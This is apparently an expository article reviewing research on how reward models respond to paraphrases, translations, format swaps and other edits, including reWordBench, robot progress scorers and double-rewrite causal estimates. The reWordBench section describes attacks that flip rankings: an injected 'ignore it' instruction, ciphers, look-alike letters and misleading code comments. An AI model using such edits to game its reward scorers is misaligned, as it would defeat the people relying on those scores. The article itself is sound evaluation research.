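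To explain the gap, Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step changes the score an implicit model gives a new response, assuming fixed representations. For an explicit model, the change depends on one representation per response, but for an implicit model it is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new response with a token in a training response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two tokens' contexts by a coefficient between −2 and 2. The coefficient is positive if the tokens are the same. If they differ, it can be negative, and tends to be when each token would have been likely in the other's place.

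An implicit reward model can lower the score of a paraphrase of a response it has just been trained to score higher, because its scores depend on the probabilities of possible next words, which must add up to 1. Suppose a chosen response reads "My answer is yes". Training makes "yes" more probable in that position, and some of the extra probability may come from "certainly", which means the same.

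Razin and colleagues analyze a simplified setting in which every response is a single token, the representations are fixed and both models can fit the training pairs perfectly. They prove that training never changes the implicit model's score difference between two tokens it hasn't seen, so its accuracy on such pairs stays at exactly 50%. With enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks at least the pairs that are ranked correctly by the widest-margin dividing line between chosen and rejected training representations. Its accuracy on new tokens therefore depends on how the representation arranges them.

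### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues tested the prediction in a small experiment in which they trained all of the models' parameters. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four chosen responses that agreed, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four rejected ones that disagreed. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from four small language models, then tested them on paraphrases such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly. The implicit models were perfect on the original wording but ranked only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs correctly, far worse than guessing.

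The researchers also examined the language models before any reward training. They found the direction in the representation that best separated the original chosen and rejected responses, then used it to rank the paraphrases. It ranked them correctly every time in models already tuned to follow instructions and about 97% of the time in the others. The representations therefore already separated agreement from disagreement before reward training began. But agreement is a simple property, and the same representations may not separate sound medical advice from unsound advice.

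The larger experiment used six language models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters each. It trained each model in three separate runs on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish. A manual check of 40 paraphrases found one that changed the meaning. The table gives average pairwise accuracy in per cent, including on mathematics and code tests that were unlike the training data.

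| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, original wording | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| Chat, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| Chat, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4 | 83.0 |

Explicit models were more accurate on all four versions of the chat data, and they did better in all 18 comparisons on the original and paraphrased responses. Razin and colleagues conclude that explicit models are more robust to changes of wording. The size of the drops supports this less clearly. Paraphrasing lowered both kinds' accuracy by about the same amount (6.5 and 6.7 points), while translation into French lowered it by 10.7 points for explicit models and only 3.0 for implicit ones. Razin and colleagues also attribute the implicit models' lower accuracy on the original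 responses to differences in wording, since even those test responses are worded differently from the training responses.

Training on mathematics gives a cleaner comparison. After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, both kinds of model scored about 97% on new pairs from the same dataset. On the mathematics questions in RewardBench, explicit models scored 98.8% and implicit ones 51.5%. The explicit models' advantage did not extend to chat, where they scored between 46.7% and 48.7%, no better than guessing. Training on the mathematics pairs apparently did not teach them to score what distinguishes a good chat answer from a bad one, much as the case at (0, 0, 1) never moves in the worked example.

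The theory does not explain why implicit models did better on code and on one of the mathematics tests after training on chat, and Razin and colleagues leave the question open. They ruled out some rival explanations for the overall gap. One was that implicit models struggle because they must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. In a puzzle where the task is to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, implicit models recognised valid routes with 99.3% accuracy but generated none. The gap also remained when explicit models averaged the representations of all the tokens in a response, and when the implicit models' scores left out the probability before training.

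Generative reward models behaved much like explicit ones in tests by Razin and colleagues. These models answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a response is correct, and the probability of "Yes" is the score. After training on chat, they averaged 66.6% on the paraphrased and translated responses, compared with 66.5% for explicit models and 60.2% for implicit ones.

### Values inherited from the base model

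If scores depend on how a representation arranges cases, then two reward models built on different language models may disagree even after identical preference training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found such a disagreement in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Gemma, to score one-word answers to 54 prompts that asked for the best or worst thing in the world. Using a dictionary that psychologists had validated, they then compared agency words, which concern individual achievement (such as "freedom" and "success"), with communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "family").

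When the prompt asked for the best thing, models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Gemma did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for a Llama-based model.

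The same split appears in the language models themselves. Christian and colleagues found it in the probabilities that Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 gave to 82 of the nouns, both before and after developers tuned the models to follow instructions. They also applied the formula for an implicit reward model to pairs of existing language models, treating Gemma as the model before training and Llama as the model after it. They weighted each word by its average probability in the two models so that words neither was likely to use did not dominate. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Word frequency in the original training text may explain part of this.

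Ready-made reward models can differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same 77,000 preference pairs and settings for both. The gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed open. When they used a different dataset and varied the amount of data, the two models came close together at about 100,000 pairs. A reward model built on Qwen, which leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did, had not converged with either of them by that number of pairs.

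"Love" and "freedom" are both reasonable answers, so none of these preferences is a mistake in the ordinary sense. But the models were trained on the same preference pairs, so neither the designers nor the annotators chose between them. The formula for a weighted sum of similarities suggests that the differences persist because preference pairs correct the score only in directions in which chosen and rejected responses differ, and few ordinary pairs are likely to contrast individual achievement with relationships. However, one-word answers are a narrow test, and the models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves had only about 2 to 3 billion parameters.

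Protecting the original representation may preserve these leanings along with its useful structure. Christian and colleagues also examined Llama-based and Gemma-based models that other developers had trained with the method from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, which preserves the model's ability to generate text. The gap between agency and communion was still striking after training on more than 630,000 pairs. The method could be the cause, but those models also differed in their training data, and Christian and colleagues say more targeted experiments are needed to tell.

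## Tests that reword a case or change its substance

Anyone who can run a reward model can edit a case and score it again. Changing only the wording tests invariance, and making a right answer wrong tests responsiveness. Wu and colleagues' reWordBench benchmark applies the first kind of test on a large scale.

### Rewording both answers

reWordBench takes its cases from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, on which leading reward models reach 95% accuracy or more. Wu and colleagues check whether the model scores each item's chosen response above the rejected one, then transform the item and check again. The result is the fall in pairwise accuracy over the items to which the transformation applies.

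In one item, the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The chosen response is "Dolphin and shark", and the rejected one lists sharks, whales and dolphins. In the paraphrased version, the prompt asks for two species "that inhabit the sea", and the chosen response becomes "Shark and dolphin". The rejected response still names three animals, so it should still score lower.

Wu and colleagues compare rankings because few edits leave quality exactly as it was. Putting ten quotation marks on each side of an answer preserves its meaning but makes it look worse, so a slightly lower score would be fair. If both answers get the quotation marks, neither gains an advantage. Comparing rankings also cancels any prompt offset, which matters because many of the transformations alter the prompt. However, some transformations barely affected accuracy but changed the raw scores drastically,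 which Wu and colleagues warn could make training unstable.

The 28 transformations are of three types. Controlled transformations use fixed templates, such as the quotation marks. Naturalistic ones imitate noise from real use, including paraphrases, typos and speech recognition errors. Domain-targeted ones apply to code, mathematics or safety. Wu and colleagues tested ten models, seven with a scoring layer (3 to 27 billion parameters) and three generative (8 to 70 billion). The table gives the pairwise accuracy, in per cent, of two models with a scoring layer before and after the transformations.

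| Transformation | Type | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around prompt and responses | controlled | 91 → 92 | 92 → 91 |
| Chosen response placed before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | controlled | 91 → 82 | 92 → 83 |
| Prompt in a simple cipher (Rot-13) | controlled | 91 → 66 | 92 → 68 |
| Paraphrase | naturalistic | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 |
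| Typing errors from neighbouring keys | naturalistic | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | naturalistic | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 |
| "# bad" after every line of both programs | domain-targeted | 93 → 93 | 96 → 94 |
| "# bad" in the chosen program, "# good" in the rejected one | domain-targeted | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 |

The look-alike letters are the most informative of the naturalistic edits. A Cyrillic "е" looks just like a Latin one, so a human reader would see no change, yet both models lost more than 30 points. They lost 4 to 6 points from typing errors, which any reader would notice. The models receive tokens rather than letter shapes, and an English word with a Cyrillic letter in it is a rare sequence of tokens.

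The cipher is weaker evidence of a bias. A model has to decode the prompt before it can judge the answers, so a fall in accuracy towards 50% may only mean that it can't decode the prompt. But another 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 92% to 28%, and to 19% with a less common cipher. If the model had only failed to understand the prompt, its accuracy would have stayed near 50%, so something in the answers must have led it to favour the wrong one.

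The comments in the code don't affect what the programs do. The rankings hardly changed when both programs carried the same comment, but when the comments mislabeled the programs, the Skywork model ranked the faulty one higher in 78% of cases.

The most accurate of the seven models with a scoring layer also lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

### Swapping the answer format

In every mathematics item in RewardBench, the correct solution happens to mark its final answer with the LaTeX command for drawing a box, while the wrong solution puts its answer under the heading "# Answer". A reward model could therefore get every one of these items right just by detecting the box command.

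Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the reasoning unchanged. In one item, a triangle inscribed in a circle has a diameter as one side and an angle of 14° at A, and the task is to find the angle at B. The correct solution subtracts 14° and the right angle at C from 180° and gets 76°. The wrong one puts the right angle at B and gets 90. After the swap, the wrong answer is in the box and the correct answer is under the heading.

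The Skywork model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. A simple model of the scores helps to interpret this. Suppose the box adds a fixed bonus b to a solution's score, and let g be the correct solution's lead without that bonus. Then

lead in the original format = g + b

lead after the swap = g − b

The correct solution wins before the swap and loses after it when g lies between −b and b. If this account is right, the format decided the ranking in more than a fifth of the items. With both solutions in the same format, accuracy would lie between 73% and 95%, so the original benchmark overstated the reward model's ability to recognise correct mathematics. The raw scores of correct solutions also fell after the swap and those of wrong ones rose, as expected with a format bonus.

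Nine of the ten models lost 2 to 23 points of accuracy in this test. InternLM2-20B rose from 94% to 95%, so a reward model can learn to rank these solutions without relying on the box.

### Training paraphrases to equal scores

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to be less sensitive to wording. They used the human ratings in HelpSteer2 and had a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters paraphrase every response. For a prompt x, a response y with rating s and a paraphrase ỹ, the training loss is

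loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term pulls the score towards the human rating. The second, weighted by α, penalises any gap between the scores of the response and its paraphrase. Wu and colleagues mostly used α = 10. With a rating of 3, a response score of 3.2 and a paraphrase score of 2.6, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 10 × 0.36 = 3.6, so the gap accounts for nearly all of the loss. The first term is still needed because a model that gave every response the same score would reduce the second to zero.

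A simpler remedy is to add the paraphrase as another training example with the same rating. In the example, the loss would then be 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. This helped less than the equal-score term. On RewardBench's Chat items, the average fall under transformation was 15.3 points with standard training, 12.2 with the extra examples and 7.9 with the equal-score term. The next table compares standard training with training that uses the equal-score term, again in per cent.

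| Items | Standard: original → transformed | Equal-score: original → transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The equal-score model's accuracy falls less when items are transformed, partly because it is less accurate on the original items. On Chat, the fall shrank by 7.4 points because accuracy was 4.3 points higher on transformed items and 3.1 points lower on the originals. On Safety, the equal-score model was less accurate on both versions, so its smaller fall was not an improvement. Wu and colleagues suggest that accuracy on Safety was lower because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety items, but it has no explicit code or mathematics either, and accuracy on transformed Reasoning items rose.

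The accuracy figures don't distinguish between two possible explanations for the drop on original items. Wu and colleagues suspect that overfitting inflates scores on the original benchmark. If so, a model that stops using cues like the box should do worse there. But the penalty could also suppress differences in wording that make one answer clearer than another.

The method did generalize to edits the model never saw in training. On Chat, the average drop under all transformations other than paraphrasing shrank from 15.9 to 8.3 points. On Chat Hard, whose items depend on subtle differences, it shrank from 17.1 to 8.9, while the drop under paraphrasing barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4.

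Wu and colleagues tested whether this improves a language model's answers by using both reward models for best-of-64 selection and by training a language model on the selected responses. An LLM judge preferred the output obtained with the equal-score model in up to 59% of comparisons with the standard one. LLM judges often favour longer answers, so the researchers repeated the comparison on pairs that differed in length by at most three tokens. The equal-score model then won 58% and 57% of the time in two best-of-64 tests, and 52% after training the language model. With 100 to 250 pairs in each test, 52% could easily be chance. The judge was the same Llama model that wrote the paraphrases, and no human readers compared the outputs.

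### Preferences that survive paraphrasing

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, gave a very different result. It tested whether reward models can tell which answer suits a particular user. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the user's known requirements and one that deliberately avoided them. When another language model paraphrased every answer, the average accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, which was within the margin of error.

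Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because InternLM2-20B was in both studies. Paraphrasing lowered its accuracy by 8 points on reWordBench, but on Personalized RewardBench its accuracy went from 59.7% to 60.0%.

How each benchmark obtained its answers probably matters. The rejected answer in RewardBench often comes from a weaker language model, so the two answers can differ in style as well as quality. A paraphrase may then remove a cue the reward model was using. In Personalized RewardBench, one model wrote both answers in similar language, which leaves fewer such cues to remove. The rewriting also differed, since Wu and colleagues paraphrased the prompt as well as the responses.

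Accuracy is also not very sensitive to reversed preferences when it starts near 60%. Suppose a paraphrase flips a random 10% of a model's preferences. At 95% accuracy, 9.5% of all pairs go from right to wrong and 0.5% go from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 9 points. At 60%, 6% go from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by only 2 points. The small changes that Ma and colleagues found are therefore compatible with a fair number of reversed preferences. Counting the reversals directly would show how many there were.

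Ma and colleagues also argue that the reward models were not relying on style. They trained simple classifiers to pick the better answer from style alone, using features such as sentence length or the frequency of words like "the" and "of", and none exceeded 65%. But the six reward models averaged only 60% to 68% before paraphrasing, so style carries enough information to account for much of their performance, although the classifiers had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own pairs. There is also a discrepancy in the scores for InternLM2-20B, which are between 63% and 67% in each subject area in the main results but average 59.7% on the original answers in the paraphrase test. That difference is larger than any of the changes the test found.

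### Rewording a robot's instructions

Robotics developers increasingly use vision-language models, which take both images and text, to score a robot's progress on a task from a recording. Rewording the task instruction doesn't change the robot's recorded behaviour, so a paraphrase that keeps the same goal should not affect the score.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, collected 2,390 recordings of real robots, each with a known level of progress, and 21,673 verified paraphrases of the instructions, about nine per recording. Some paraphrases replace words, some rearrange the sentence, and some switch between describing the action and describing its goal. "Put the cup on the shelf" could become "The cup should end up on the shelf".

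Scores from both proprietary and open models often changed substantially, and in some cases the score for the same behaviour went from failure to success. Scores became less stable as the paraphrases moved further from the original wording. Larger models and models that reasoned explicitly before scoring were not reliably more stable. Dedicated reward models, trained on robot recordings, were much more stable than general-purpose ones.

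Shifts caused by wording matter more for a robot's progress score than a prompt offset does in best-of-n selection. The progress score often has a fixed meaning, with 0 for no progress and 1 for completion, so a shift can end an attempt too early or reward a failed one.

Few robotics benchmarks test the effect of rewording an instruction. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, compares 13 test sets and lists RoboRMBench as the only one that targets paraphrases. Another benchmark, in *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026), has ten wordings for each instruction but only 54 recordings, and its published results do not separate the effect of wording from the difficulty of the scenes.

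### Keeping the look and changing the outcome

A scorer that ignored the instruction would pass all of these paraphrase tests, so a test of responsiveness has to change the substance of the case. Memmel and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked for a progress score at each moment, but told the model that the task was to unfold the shirt. The model wrote a short program that measured how much each frame differed from the one before, so movement raised the score whether or not it helped unfold the shirt.

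They then paired every video in their benchmark with every instruction. Models trained on robot data gave high scores mainly to the matching pairs, while existing methods that prompted a model without further training often scored mismatched pairs highly too. Their own method prevents this by calling the model once to describe the video, without showing it the task, and again to compare that description with the instruction. The method gave mismatched pairs scores of zero.

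Mismatched instructions are a fairly easy test, because the video usually looks wrong for the task. The survey's own benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, is harder. Its 1,117 videos show real attempts, selected because they have the usual signs of success but fail. In one, a robot wipes a table with a rag but leaves the stain. In others, a robot picks up an object, carries it smoothly and puts it down in the wrong place.

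None of the 27 scorers in the study handled all the cases. The best one gave few failed attempts a score as high as a typical completed one, but three others did so for at least half. Wrong placements were especially hard to detect. The score should fall when an object lands in the wrong place, yet every specialised model missed at least half of these decreases. General-purpose models were much better at detecting that a robot had dropped something. A dropped object looks like a setback in any task, but a wrong placement looks like progress unless it is checked against the instruction.

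### Removing the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on written solutions to mathematics questions. They examined reward models that estimate the probability that a solution is correct. Most were process reward models, which score a solution step by step, and for these they used the score of the last step. Xu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each question and scored them before and after one of several changes.

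Deleting the question had little effect on the scores. Replacing it with a different question had a moderate effect, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones had the largest. Removing parts of the solution also changed the scores, especially when those parts were later steps, and scores changed most when only the final answer remained.

Removing the question had almost as little effect on choosing between solutions. A language model answered 64.4% of problems correctly on average across four datasets. Its accuracy rose to 66.5% when a reward model picked the best of 16 solutions, and to 66.1% when the reward model picked without seeing the question. Xu and colleagues conclude that these reward models check whether a solution is coherent rather than whether it solves the problem.

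Part of this behaviour is reasonable. Suppose a question asks how many pencils are in 12 boxes of 8, and the solution reads "12 × 8 = 96". Without the question, a scorer can still check the multiplication. It can't check that 12 and 8 are the right numbers, but a strong language model seldom copies numbers wrongly, so most errors in its solutions will be in the working. If the question is changed to boxes of 5, the same solution is wrong and its score should fall. Some of the large effect of altering numbers is therefore what a good scorer should produce.

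The moderate effect of a completely different question is harder to defend. A solution about pencils is at least as wrong for a question about trains as for one about boxes of 5, but the scores changed less when the question was completely different. Xu and colleagues measured the absolute size of each change and pooled correct and incorrect solutions, so their figures don't show how often a correct solution lost its high score when its question changed.

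### Harmless and harmful edits together

A single study can measure both properties by making harmless and harmful edits to the same solutions. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) does this with eight kinds of edit to solutions from ProcessBench, a public set of mathematical reasoning with marked errors. GPT-4o wrote the edits, and the researchers put them through a validation process. An earlier version of the paper introduced the framework as PRMProbe.

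One test used two process reward models with 7 billion parameters each, one from Skywork and one from the Qwen family. Both give scores between 0 and 1. Rephrasing a solution, or adding or removing redundant words, changed the great majority of scores by less than 0.1, so by this measure both models were close to invariant to such rewording.

The Skywork and Qwen models responded differently to the harmful edits. When a solution appeared under an unrelated question, the Skywork model's score typically fell by about 0.8, while the Qwen model's usually stayed high. When the edit inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, the Qwen model's score fell by the full 1 point in many cases and hardly at all in many others, while the Skywork model's score fell less overall.

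The difference may come from what each model learned to do. The Skywork model estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, which depends on the question. The Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, and a solution to a different problem may not contain one. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that such models detect the style of good reasoning rather than verify its logic. These edits support a weaker conclusion, since each model at least sometimes detected one kind of corruption that a judge of style alone would probably have missed.

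Stability under rephrasing does not extend to every harmless edit either. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested five process reward models on 4,687 chains of reasoning, using edits designed to leave correctness unchanged. They measured inflated scores separately from lost sensitivity to correctness. Math-Shepherd, one of the models, reacted most strongly to edits involving position, which inflated 32.8% of its scores and lowered the correlation between its scores and correctness by 0.15.

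### When the edit changes quality

In any of these invariance tests, the edit itself may have made an answer better or worse. Some of the edits in reWordBench clearly did. Converting text to speech and back turned "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark", which no longer names two animals properly. Wu and colleagues discarded versions that scored too low on a standard measure of sentence similarity to the original, but a sentence can lose the word "not" and still score as very similar. They acknowledge that their paraphrases aren't guaranteed to keep the meaning, though small manual checks looked reasonable.

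Editing both answers in the same way helps only if the edit degrades them equally. A paraphrase can obscure the one detail that made the chosen answer better, and the risk is greatest for items where the preference depends on such a detail.

Paraphrasing lowered the Skywork reward model's accuracy from 91% to 75% in reWordBench. If the model is indifferent to wording and guesses whenever a paraphrase has erased the difference in quality, its accuracy on those pairs would fall from 91% to 50% on average. Paraphrases would then have to erase the difference in about 39% of pairs to explain the whole drop. If they reversed the order of quality instead, about 20% would be enough. Both figures seem high for a capable paraphraser. When Razin and colleagues checked 40 of their own paraphrases, written by a different language model, one had changed the meaning. Bad paraphrases could still explain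 part of the drop.

A model that guesses is right half the time, so erased differences also can't push accuracy below 50%. They can't explain the 22% accuracy in the test with misleading code comments, where the programs ran exactly as before. The safest invariance tests guarantee by design what stays the same. For example, some use look-alike letters that no reader can distinguish, and others keep the robot recordings the same while changing the instruction.

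Responsiveness tests have the opposite weakness, because a harmful edit usually changes nearness as well as quality. A solution paired with an unrelated question shares few words with it, so a scorer could pass by comparing vocabulary without checking the mathematics. It could catch altered numbers by checking whether the numbers in the solution appear in the question. A stricter test would change "8 more than" to "8 fewer than" in the question, so that every number and nearly all the words still match.

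## Measuring the effect of one property when rewriting changes others

Few properties can be changed in isolation, the way a Latin letter can be swapped for a Cyrillic lookalike. When a language model lengthens an answer, it may also fix typos, add a list and make the tone more formal. If the score then rises, any of these other changes could be the cause. Comparing existing long and short answers avoids rewriting, but those answers may also differ in more than length.

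### Why averages mislead

Let W be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The naive estimate of the effect of length is

average score where W = 1 − average score where W = 0

Suppose a scorer gives helpful answers 2 points and unhelpful ones 0, regardless of length. If 80% of the long answers are helpful but only 40% of the short ones are, long answers average 1.6 points and short ones 0.8. The naive estimate of length's effect is then 0.8 points when the true effect is 0, and collecting more answers of the same kind will not correct it.

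The quantity of interest is the average treatment effect (ATE), a term from the statistics of experiments:

ATE = E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))]

The average treatment effect (ATE) of a property is E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))], where R is the score, x is the prompt, y(1) is the answer with the property, y(0) is the same answer without it, and E is the average over all cases. If the property is length, the average can also be taken over only the answers that were originally long, or only those that were originally short. These two results may differ, because cutting a padded answer is not the reverse of padding a terse one. An ATE of zero doesn't show that the property never affects the score, because increases in some cases can cancel out decreases in others.

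To estimate the ATE, someone has to write the missing version of each answer.

### Rewriting twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write the missing version of each answer by making the answer longer or shorter and changing nothing else. GPT-4o changed other things too. For example, it also removed stray HTML tags when it shortened film reviews.

Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite back and leave the original out of the comparison. A long answer becomes a short rewrite and then a new long one, and the estimate compares the scores of these two rewrites. GPT-4o has by then cleaned up both texts, so the clean-up should not contribute to the difference. For a single answer, the estimated effect is

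- if the original has the property: R(rewritten to 0, then back to 1) − R(rewritten to 0)
- if it does not: R(rewritten to 1) − R(rewritten to 1, then back to 0)

The average over all the answers estimates the ATE.

Suppose a scorer starts from 5 points, adds 0.5 if an answer is long, and subtracts 1 if it has typos. The rewriter always corrects typos.

| Original | Original's score | Rewrite | Rewrite of rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
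|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with typos | 4.0 | 5.5 (long, clean) | 5.0 (short, clean) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Long, with typos | 4.5 | 5.0 (short, clean) | 5.5 (long, clean) | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The true effect of length is 0.5, and the double rewrite gives that value both times. The single-rewrite errors cancel if there are equal numbers of long and short originals and typos are equally common in both. If only the long originals have typos, the errors do not cancel.

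For example, one test examined whether starting a film review with a vowel changes its score. One review begins "Imagine that you aer asked by yoru date" and scores 0.064 with ArmoRM, an open reward model. The rewrite begins "Picture being asked by your date" and scores 0.096. Rewriting that version to start with a vowel again gives "Imagine being asked by your date", which scores 0.095. The single-rewrite estimate is that the vowel lowers the score by 0.032, but the double-rewrite estimate is only 0.001.

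### The theorem and its two assumptions

Reber and colleagues describe an answer in terms of the target property W, features Z that rewriting does not change (such as the topic), and features ξ that it may change (such as punctuation).

One assumption is that the effects of off-target changes on the score are additive:

R = A(x, W, Z) + B(x, ξ)

The other is that every rewrite draws its new ξ at random from the same distribution, regardless of the original and the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o would then write in the same GPT-like style whether it was lengthening or shortening.

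The theorem says that under these assumptions the double-rewrite estimates are unbiased, meaning correct on average, and that their typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n answers. It also requires bounded scores, independently sampled cases and a population that includes answers with and without the property. The core of the proof is one subtraction. For an answer that started with the property, let ξ₁ come from the first rewrite and ξ₂ from the second. The difference in scores is

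[A(x, 1, Z) + B(x, ξ₂)] − [A(x, 0, Z) + B(x, ξ₁)]

Since ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution, the B terms cancel on average, leaving the true effect, A(x, 1, Z) − A(x, 0, Z).

Additivity fails if typos lower the score of a short answer by 1 point and that of a long one by 2. Lengthening a clean answer still adds 0.5, but lengthening one with typos lowers its score by 0.5. The double rewrite compares only clean texts, so its estimate is 0.5 for both answers.

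The assumption about direction fails if the rewriter adds bullet points whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them whenever it shortens one. The two rewrites then differ in format as well as length, so the estimated effect of length includes any bonus for bullet points.

The first rewrite can also remove content that the second cannot restore. In one example, an answer about treatment options for anxiety scored 0.164. Asked to make it less helpful, GPT-4o wrote "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. Asked to make that more helpful, it requested more details, and the score fell to 0.040. By the double-rewrite estimate, helpfulness slightly lowers this answer's score. Reber and colleagues did not show GPT-4o the original prompts, and they acknowledge that this could be a problem for properties such as helpfulness. The method is therefore better suited to testing whether style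 affects a reward model's scores than whether quality does.

### How far the estimates differ

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a case where they roughly knew the answer. They used a small classifier that scores how positive a film review is, so length should hardly affect its scores. They built versions of a dataset of about 9,000 reviews in which length and sentiment were increasingly correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. As the correlation grew, the naive estimate of the effect of length became large, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

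In a similar test with ArmoRM, the naive estimate of the effect of helpfulness rose as helpful answers were made more likely to be complex. Both rewrite estimates stayed nearly constant, and the double-rewrite estimate changed less.

The double-rewrite method also changed the conclusions about some reward models. The naive estimate overstated how much FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 favours length. Another developer had built a version of that model to reduce its length bias, and the double-rewrite estimate suggests that this worked but that the new version penalises complex answers. ArmoRM showed neither problem.

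Single and double rewrites gave substantially different results for several properties and datasets, including the effect of length on ArmoRM's scores for ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit. The paper lists the scores of eight randomly sampled ELI5 answers and their rewrites. Averaged over these eight, the naive estimate is 0.014, the single-rewrite estimate is 0.019 and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.002. Eight answers are too few to measure the effect, but in this sample most of the apparent benefit of length comes from the rewriter cleaning up the text.

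Nobody knows the true effect for real reward models. If single and double rewrites give different estimates, off-target changes matter, but the double rewrite may not have removed them all.

### When the property is familiarity

The method could next be applied to familiarity by rewriting an unusual answer in familiar words, rewriting it back into unusual ones, and comparing the scores. But a language model's rewriting probably makes text more predictable whatever the instruction. Familiarity would then be both the property being measured and a side effect of rewriting, and the double rewrite might remove much of the variation it is meant to study. This concern is an inference, since Reber and colleagues did not test familiarity.

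Asking a language model to improve texts can also make them more predictable and more alike. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three language models improve 300 personal stories and measured the perplexity of the results with GPT-2, an older model. Average perplexity fell from 22.8 to 17.7 for GPT-5.4's rewrites, to 20.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6's and to 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Instructions to preserve style may not prevent the texts from becoming more alike. Claude's rewrites reduced the variation between stories on 45 of 58 measures of style with an ordinary prompt, and on 55 when the prompt asked it to preserve the author's voice.

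Suppose, for example, that a scorer subtracts 0.5 for each point of surprise score. An unusual original has a surprise score of 3.5, and its familiar rewrite has 2.0. When the rewriter is asked to make the familiar version unusual again, the surprise score rises only to 2.6. The two rewrites therefore differ by 0.3 in the scorer's rating, whereas the original and the familiar rewrite differ by 0.75. The double-rewrite estimate is correct for the two texts it compares, but they differ much less in familiarity than texts people write do.

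Measuring the surprise score of both rewrites would partly solve this. Dividing 0.3 by the gap of 0.6 recovers the scorer's 0.5 per point. This works only if the effect is linear, and it doesn't measure the effect for text stranger than the rewriter produces.

Repeated rewriting may also make text more familiar, even when it targets another property, such as length. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models paraphrase their own output for 15 rounds. Each paraphrase became easier to predict from the one before, until the texts mostly alternated between two similar forms. Because predictability was measured given the preceding text, this does not prove that the wording became more common in general. If rewriting does make wording more common, the second rewrite would be more familiar than the first, contrary to the assumption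 that both draw ξ from the same distribution. If the scorer also gives familiar text higher scores, the method would overestimate the benefit of length for long originals and underestimate it for short ones.

A different rewriter might change fewer other properties. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) compared rephrasings by LLaMA, which writes one token at a time, and LLaDA, a diffusion language model that starts from masked text and fills it in over several steps. LLaMA's versions had much lower perplexity than both the originals and LLaDA's versions, and LLaDA's stayed closer to the original wording. People could also write the unusual versions, but that would be slower and might still change other properties.

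### A paraphrase as the control

Another approach leaves the off-target changes in and compares the targeted edit's effect with that of an ordinary paraphrase. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them, which alone would have looked like evidence of bias. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed its answer in 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable share.

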